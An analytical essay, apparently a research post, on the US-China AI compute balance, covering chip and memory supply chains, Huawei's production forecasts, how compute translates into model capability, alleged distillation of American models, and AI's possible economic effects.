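American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the total stock, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. The chips are mostly made elsewhere. TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages nearly all the leading processors, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 50 and 33 percent of world revenue from this memory, and the American company Micron took 18 percent (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

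The tightest of these chokepoints has moved from advanced packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four main American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) bought nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the bottleneck in 2025, with the four buying almost the entire world supply in the second half of the year. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the ASML machines inside them. Memory now makes up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

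Processors were easier to get because AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Phones and computers used most of the rest, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory have almost no buyers outside AI, so increasing their supply requires new factories. As AI chips move to newer production methods and take a larger share of the best wafers, a smaller share is left for AI companies to buy away from other industries.

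The United States therefore holds the largest stock of chips but cannot replenish it alone. TSMC began production in America in 2025, but Taiwan still makes most of the processors, and a crisis there would directly disrupt American supply. The countries at the chokepoints are no more self-sufficient. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, ASML needs chipmakers such as TSMC to buy them, and Korean memory is of little use without processors. Most of the memory and packaging for AI chips goes to American designers.

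### Huawei's production

China is trying to build every stage of this chain at home, with Huawei as its leading chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, averaging 3.9 H100-equivalents each against 0.6 for Huawei's. Huawei's total output would therefore be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The figure rises to only 6 percent at the ends of the forecast's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

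Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's production of AI compute, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Memory is what limits Huawei's numbers at present. Its forecast output for 2026 divides as follows:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
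|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16 percent of these chips would contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign-made stacks of this memory in late 2024, shortly before American export controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

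CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to fill the gap. It planned in October 2026 to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, but only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, according to Popa, citing Reuters. About 70 percent of SK Hynix's chips work. At those rates, a CXMT factory would produce about a third as many working chips as an SK Hynix factory of the same size. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation.

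In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet had high-bandwidth memory in volume, so the forecast of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory looks optimistic. Removing all of these chips would barely change the overall result, though. Each counts for about half an H100, so Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, from 3.8 to 3.3 percent of Nvidia's output.

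The shortage also shows in prices. Huawei has raised the indicated price of the 950DT to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI's forecast had assumed $20,000. The 950DT would have matched Nvidia's B300 at that price in memory speed per dollar, the measure on which Huawei does best, but at the new price it offers about half as much as the B300.

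### The gap between the chips themselves

Huawei's processors are weak mainly because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

Older machines also waste more silicon. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, at below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of process. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fault, so Huawei made the 950's two processor pieces about 40 percent smaller than those of the 910C, the chip it replaces. On the H100 scale the 950 therefore counts for about 0.51, less than the 0.76 of its predecessor.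 (The scale is a little unfair to the 950, which can also do quicker, less precise arithmetic that the scale ignores.)

On that less precise arithmetic Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. It breaks down the difference in total output by comparing what each company could make if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

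Nvidia's lead in output = its lead in usable memory × its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power is the gap in memory multiplied by the gap in computation per gigabyte. That is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. Chinese memory makers would close most of their gap in those two years, but Nvidia's overall lead would only halve because it would be getting so much more computation from each gigabyte. By 2028, more memory alone would no longer do much to help Huawei catch up.

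Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output with Chinese memory rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to only 3.2 percent in 2028. This would help China more with inference than with training, because running a finished model for users often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory.

### What could change the forecast

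More high-bandwidth memory would let Huawei make more AI chips, but even a very large increase would leave it far behind Nvidia. In a scenario that Epoch AI considers optimistic, China's capacity to make this memory grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei's output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

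Huawei may also have memory that the forecast did not include. Downing reports that it is shipping some of its own without naming the manufacturer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the density of data connections of the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Denser connections could make the memory faster, but they don't solve the problem of making it in quantity, and more complex parts are usually harder to make.

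Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them. One of its current systems joins 384 chips, and a system due at the end of 2026 joins 8,192, while Nvidia's standard cabinet joins 72. In the largest Huawei system, distant chips share connections that may become congested, so the benefit depends on software that keeps related work on nearby chips. That software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run still failed. But Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help improve the software, and better software is probably Huawei's cheapest way to narrow the gap before 2030.

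Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processors on top of one another, which fits in more transistors without better lithography. It already does this in a phone chip and intends to do it in an AI chip in 2030. Stacking is harder with large chips because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, and a stack works only if every layer does. If 70 percent of phone-sized pieces work, only about 12 percent of pieces six times as large will work at the same defect rate. About half of two-layer stacks would then work at the phone size, but only about one in a hundred at the larger size. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, using a denser manufacturing process than Huawei's.

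Imports could change China's position much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also says that even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

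Some people in the industry have been more impressed by China's progress. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", though he was also lobbying for permission to sell chips there. Blablová and Rahman disagreed with him about China's overall position but found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on paper, with the best Huawei chip only three times slower than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic. Within fourteen months, their colleagues at Epoch AI expected the gap to widen until at least 2027. The measures differ, but the change of direction is a reason for caution about any forecast for 2030.

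### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the few places where outsiders can see how much computing power China's own chips provide in practice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site's growth from satellite images, using moving cooling-tower fans and parked cars as signs that a building is in use. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and three buildings were running by August 2026. They have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draw 170 megawatts excluding cooling, and cost $6.4 billion.

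That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana. It uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the plans for Colossus 2 in 2025 implied about 1.1.

China has enough electricity to run its AI chips. It generates around 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as the United States. If China had enough Huawei chips to match Nvidia's entire output for 2026, and ran them as inefficiently as Horinger does, they would need about 48 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is more than all the world's AI data centres used at the end of 2025, but only about 4 percent of what China generates. The chips Huawei will actually make this year would need less than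 2 gigawatts.

Abundant power allows China to use inefficient chips, and it spares Chinese companies some of the long waits for a grid connection that delay American data centres. But it cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so China's advantage in electricity will become important only when it can get enough of them. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects the balance to shift after 2030, when China may have mastered advanced lithography and American data centres may be running short of power. This is one person's opinion, but the order of events is plausible.

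### How quickly a share goes out of date

All these shares refer to a stock that is growing at a remarkable rate. If quarterly sales keep growing about 2.5 times a year, the recent pace by Epoch AI's count, the total stock ends up growing just as fast. A country that buys nothing then sees its share shrink by a factor of 2.5 every year:

share after *t* years = starting share ÷ 2.5^*t*

Suppose a country owns 10 of the world's 100 chips, and the world total grows 2.5-fold each year. If the country buys no more, its share falls from 10 percent to 4 percent after one year, 1.6 percent after two and 0.6 percent after three, even though all its chips still work. To stay at 10 percent, it would have to buy 15 chips in the first year, 1.5 times its original stock.

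At this rate of growth, 60 percent of the world's chips are less than a year old and 84 percent are less than two. When the clusters were counted in May 2025, the world's stock was less than a quarter of its present size. A latecomer can also rise quickly, since a country with no chips that buys a tenth of one year's production ends the year with 6 percent of the world total. A lead in compute consists mostly of what a country bought in the past two years, unlike Britain's naval lead before 1914, which took generations to build.

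China's share of the world's AI computing power could change quickly, and over the next year or two it will depend more on the chips China can buy abroad than on those it can make. Suppose China began 2026 with 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and the world total reaches 50 million by the end of the year. If China adds only the 1.1 million that its own companies are likely to make, its share falls from 10 percent to about 6. To stay at 10 percent, it would have to import another 1.9 million, legally or otherwise. If it instead imported three million H200s, each worth about one H100 on this scale, on top of its own production, its share would rise to about 12 percent.

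## How much does more computing power improve a country's AI?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. The gap is small partly because a developer has to multiply its compute to gain each further step in model quality. But the number of copies of a finished model that a country can run grows in proportion to its chips.

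### Three uses of compute

Developers use compute to train better models, usually in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing proofs and programs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers also need chips for experiments, since the surest way to find out whether a new method works is to train models with it. The remaining use is inference, which means running trained models. With more chips, developers can run more copies of a model and let each copy reason for longer, which improves its answers to hard questions.

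A single training run takes only a small part of a leading developer's compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at a million H100-equivalents or more. Using all its chips, Anthropic could have completed the run in about three days, and China, with roughly two million H100-equivalents, could have done it in a day and a half.

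So China has enough chips to train a model of this size many times over. But its smaller stock limits how many ideas its researchers can try before the training run, and how many people and agents can use the resulting model.

### What seven times the compute is worth

Researchers judge pretraining by a model's loss, which is roughly its average surprise at text it has not seen before. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict well. Loss falls as compute rises, approximately according to a power law:

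*L* = *L*₀ + *A* ÷ (*e* × *C*)^*α*

Here *C* is the compute that goes into training and *e* is the efficiency of the methods. Multiplying the two gives what Epoch AI and others call "effective compute". A method that needs half as many operations for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent *α* is small, and early studies of language models found values close to 0.05. At 0.05, seven times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by only 9 percent, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute.

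Nobody can say directly what a 9 percent lower loss is worth to a ministry or a bank. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than fifty tests of AI into one scale, is easier to interpret. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Over roughly the same period OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, two of them close to threefold and one fourfold. At threefold, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, and 14 points came with it. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as its steady climb suggests, then having *k* times as much compute is worth

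points = 14 × log *k* ÷ log 12

By this estimate, a country that doubles its compute gains about 4 points. A country with seven times a rival's compute has an advantage of about 11 points, or a little over nine months of progress. Returns on spending diminish steeply, because going from two million chips to four million adds the same 4 points as going from one million to two million.

This estimate is rough and probably overstates the effect of compute. The efficiency figures mostly concern pretraining, but much of the recent improvement has come afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses chips but first required researchers to work out how to do it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure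 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's published losses that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. If such methods contributed to the 14 points a year, chips contributed less than the estimate assumes, and a sevenfold advantage in compute is worth fewer than 11 points.

### How far behind China's models are

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is also a rough measure of China's position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the public release of the weights of a model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By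 December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

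| Measure | Lag | ECI points, at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | 3.6 |
| Average lag on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months | 4.7 |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | 5.1 |
| Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | 7.0 to 8.2 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 9.3 to 11.7 |

The conversion into points is only approximate. It gives a gap of 4.7 points, but Epoch AI also measured the average gap on the index directly and got 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The conversion gives a lower figure partly because leading models have lately improved by more than 14 points a year, and partly because the frontier moves in jumps. For example, if the best closed model goes from 150 to 160 on June 1 and an open-weight model reaches 151 on July 1, the lag is one month but the gap is 9 points.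 Measuring in months therefore understates the gap, and the 8 points are the better figure to compare with the 11 that a sevenfold advantage in compute would predict.

China does only a little better than its share of the world's chips would suggest. On private benchmarks, which are harder to prepare a model for, its lag is almost exactly the nine months that the estimate gives. This is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than the commonly cited three-month gap would be.

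The gap has also moved in ways that compute doesn't explain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, tracks it on Epoch AI's index. The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 arrived, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. By the formula above, a 26-point lead would take about a hundred times a rival's compute and a 3-point lead less than twice, but the ratio of American to Chinese compute cannot have changed that far in sixteen months. Chinese companies were mostly new to large language models in 2023, and they gained mainly knowledge over the next year and a half.

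### Why the gap is not wider

National totals are only part of the answer, because a Chinese developer competes with individual companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and much of America's compute is used for other work. China as a whole has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI alone had access to 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

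The ranking of American companies by compute does not match their ranking by the quality of their models either. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about 70 percent of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison a year later. Meta owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, yet Epoch AI described Meta in May 2026 as spending heavily to catch up. Amazon owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI compute, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December, much further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may have used only a fraction of its chips for Ergo, in which case the size of a company's stock is a poor guide to the models it will produce.

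In 2025, Blablová and Rahman described China's chips as spread over dozens of developers, in what Chinese state media called the "Hundred Model War". If a single company had held all of China's chips, equivalent to two million H100s, it would have started 2026 with somewhat more compute than OpenAI. Beijing could in principle order the chips to be pooled this way, but the other companies' customers would lose their service.

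Better methods also reduce the amount of compute a follower needs. Efficiency improves three to four times a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level falls by about a third in four months. At that rate, a rival with a seventh of the compute would have to wait 17 to 21 months for efficiency gains alone to make up the difference. If the rival's own chips also grew at OpenAI's pace, the wait would fall to eight or nine months, the same as the predicted gap, so something else has to account for a lag of three or four months.

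Published research may help followers catch up, since they can read about a method that took the leader months of failed experiments to find. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of the progress was freely available to anyone. They took one openly published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, public sources made training 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling efficiency every year. The largest of these runs would take one H100 chip about seven hours. It is uncertain whether the proportions hold for models that need ten million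 times as much computation, but much of the knowledge is clearly available for free.

Chinese developers can also use more compute than China's national share implies, because they rent chips abroad. If rentals doubled the compute available to them, the American advantage would fall from about seven to one to less than four to one, and the expected gap would fall from 11 points to 7. That would be enough to explain why the measured gap is only 8 points. Nobody has published a reliable figure for these rentals, so it is hard to tell whether they explain the difference.

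### Learning from American models

American officials favour another explanation, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model answers questions or demonstrates how to do a task, and developers train the weaker model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the compute that learning by trial and error would otherwise require. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it again.

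Chinese researchers have used American AI models to train Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) found examples of military institutions doing the same in a review of more than 80 papers and patents.

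Anthropic alleges that the practice has reached an industrial scale. According to SCSP, the company says four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

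These numbers come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and even if they are accurate, they don't match results well. DeepSeek brought the gap down to 3 points with by far the fewest alleged exchanges, and Moonshot made the current leader with about an eighth of Alibaba's count. The comparison is imperfect, because the counts cover different periods and only one American teacher, and because a few thousand well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones. Still, if the volume of distillation alone had brought Chinese models close to the frontier, Alibaba should be well ahead of Moonshot.

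When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique of AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Their defence has some force, because developers in many countries distil models, the practice is not illegal, and OpenAI and Anthropic object to it mainly through terms of service that restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. But it does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

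An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which wants stronger action against it, concedes that benchmark scores alone cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the other factors. The view that distillation is one factor among several fits the evidence better, because distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A developer also still needs a good pretrained model to start from and the compute to produce it.

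### Efficiency helps the country with more chips too

Those who emphasize compute reply that a better method multiplies what its user can do with the chips it has. If a Chinese laboratory triples its efficiency and American ones do not, a sevenfold disadvantage in effective compute shrinks to about 2.3-fold. Once the Americans adopt the method, the disadvantage is sevenfold again, and both countries get three times as much from their chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so their rivals can examine what they have done.

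The leaders are less open about their own discoveries, and in 2026 they seem to have made large ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the AI evaluation group METR, analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. Loss, expressed as the logarithm of a model's perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. More chips alone could hardly explain this. Under a power law, if effective compute had been doubling every year, for example, it would now have to grow 128-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

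The most likely explanation is better methods combined with chips that OpenAI had not previously used for pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and that when it solved the problem in the spring, it could use two years of ordinary research and a backlog of available compute at once. If so, the steep slope reflects a one-time catch-up and is a poor basis for forecasts. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend may be an artefact of measurement, but thinks this unlikely.

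If the methods are new and secret, followers cannot copy them from a published paper, and the gap should widen. Released models show little sign of this so far. Epoch AI earlier put the lag of open-weight models at three months and 7 points. Its 2026 average is four months and 8 points, though Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer than that. But the gap between the models American and Chinese developers have in their laboratories may be several months greater than the gap between their released models. Anthropic's chief scientist published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that the public cannot use, and the last of them scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心.

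Unreleased models would matter especially to a country that relies on distillation, because outsiders cannot query them. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Such a country can stay close behind the leader for years without being able to overtake it. It is unclear how many Chinese developers rely on distillation this heavily, because the same companies also do original research.

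### The same model on fewer chips

A country that matches its rival's best model still needs chips to run it. The number of copies it can run grows in proportion to its chips rather than logarithmically, so seven times as many chips of the same type can run seven times as many copies. For example, American and Chinese companies can both use the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the United States has the chips to run about seven times as many copies of it as China does.

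Running models for users also leaves fewer chips for research. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, and each needs a million to serve its own users. The United States has 13 million left for training and experiments and China has one million, so a seven-to-one advantage in chips becomes thirteen to one in research. If China's users need 1.5 million, it becomes twenty-six to one. As AI becomes more useful, demand from users grows and takes a larger share of chips from research in the country that has fewer.

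Chinese companies have tried to ease their shortage of advanced chips by dividing the work between two kinds. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their finished models on Huawei processors and save their Nvidia chips for training. More than 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in the researchers' data were trained on Western hardware. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Six months later, DeepSeek-R1 came within 3 points of the American frontier.

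## Does AI make the countries that have it richer?

Whether the sevenfold American advantage in chips makes the country richer depends on how much the agents running on them add to what its people already produce. Economists usually start from a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to what goes into it. Including AI agents takes one extra term:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × (*H* + *aC*)^0.6

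*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* covers everything else, such as technology and good government. As before, *H* + *aC* is a country's workers plus its chips, with each chip counted as *a* workers. Here *C* includes only the chips running agents. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of American income, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put at 60 percent in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. With this exponent, 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent.

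### How many workers is a chip worth?

A rough estimate of *a* requires knowing how fast a chip produces text and how much text a task takes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. This assumes that each request includes 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for coding agents. These chips provide roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute and are equivalent to 8 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent could produce 750 tokens a second, or 2.7 million an hour.

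According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. One H100-equivalent could therefore do between 2.7 and 27 hours of human work every hour. Running all week, it could do the work of 11 to 113 people working 40 hours each.

Suppose again that the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, and that each uses half of them to run agents.

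| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 160 million | 730 million |
| H100-equivalents running agents | 7 million | 1 million |
| Added workers if *a* = 11 | 77 million | 11 million |
| Rise in output if *a* = 11 | 27% | 1% |
| Rise in output if *a* = 113 | 191% | 9% |

Even the low value of *a* would make the American economy more than a quarter larger, which has not happened. The example assumes that agents succeed as often as people and need no supervision, that Kimi uses as many tokens as GPT-5, that the chips are never idle, and that capital stays the same. Its least realistic assumption is that agents can do any kind of work.

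The speed of the chips is also uncertain, because it depends on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, a cabinet of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second, and all the GB200 and GB300 chips together produce 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, the total falls to 500 million a second. Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was 7 million "digital workers" on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. Its 90 percent range ran from 400,000 workers to around 300 million.

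Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites findings that an agent can use 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, and that failed attempts use four times the resources of successful ones. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy peaked at a middling level of token use. Agents often used the extra tokens to view the same files again or to keep going after they had already found a solution that worked.

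### Bottlenecks

Adding *H* and *aC* treats people and agents as interchangeable, which they rarely are. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When it is below one, the two are poor substitutes, and having much more of one helps little without more of the other.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a reason to expect an elasticity of substitution below one. In its model, each firm needs a fixed amount of manual work and a fixed amount of time checking the AI's output for every unit it produces, so it can't substitute one for the other. Under some further assumptions, an economy made up of such firms has an elasticity below one.

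If the elasticity is 0.5, for example, the country's effective labour is

*L* = 1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *X* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *Z*)

*X* is the amount of work of the kind agents can do, *Z* is the amount of all other work, and *s* is the weight of the first kind in the economy. Both *X* and *Z* equal 1 before agents arrive. The table shows what happens to *L* when chips increase *X* and nothing else changes.

| Weight of work agents can do | Twice as much | Ten times as much | Unlimited |
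|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

If the work that agents can do has a weight of 20 percent in total labour, unlimited agents raise effective labour by a quarter and output by 14 percent. A country that already has ten times as much agent work gains almost nothing from more chips. It gains far more from better models that widen the range of work agents can do, but such models reach rival countries within months.

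The ceiling can rise, because people whose work agents take over can do other work. If everyone in the 50 percent case moved to the work agents cannot do, *Z* would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. Robots could raise it further, but physical work may require far more computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes, for illustration, that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations. At that rate, matching one manual worker would take a robot and about 140 H100s running at top speed.

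Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks can hold growth down for long. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the scenarios for transformative AI, on "weak links" that keep growth from accelerating even after AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. It also cites a model in which growth still explodes if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

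### Estimates since 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

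20% of GDP in exposed tasks × 23% worth automating × 27% cost saving × 53.5% labour share = 0.66%

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues, who work with the AI developer Anthropic, published three scenarios based on a similar calculation.

| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share automated | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
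|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

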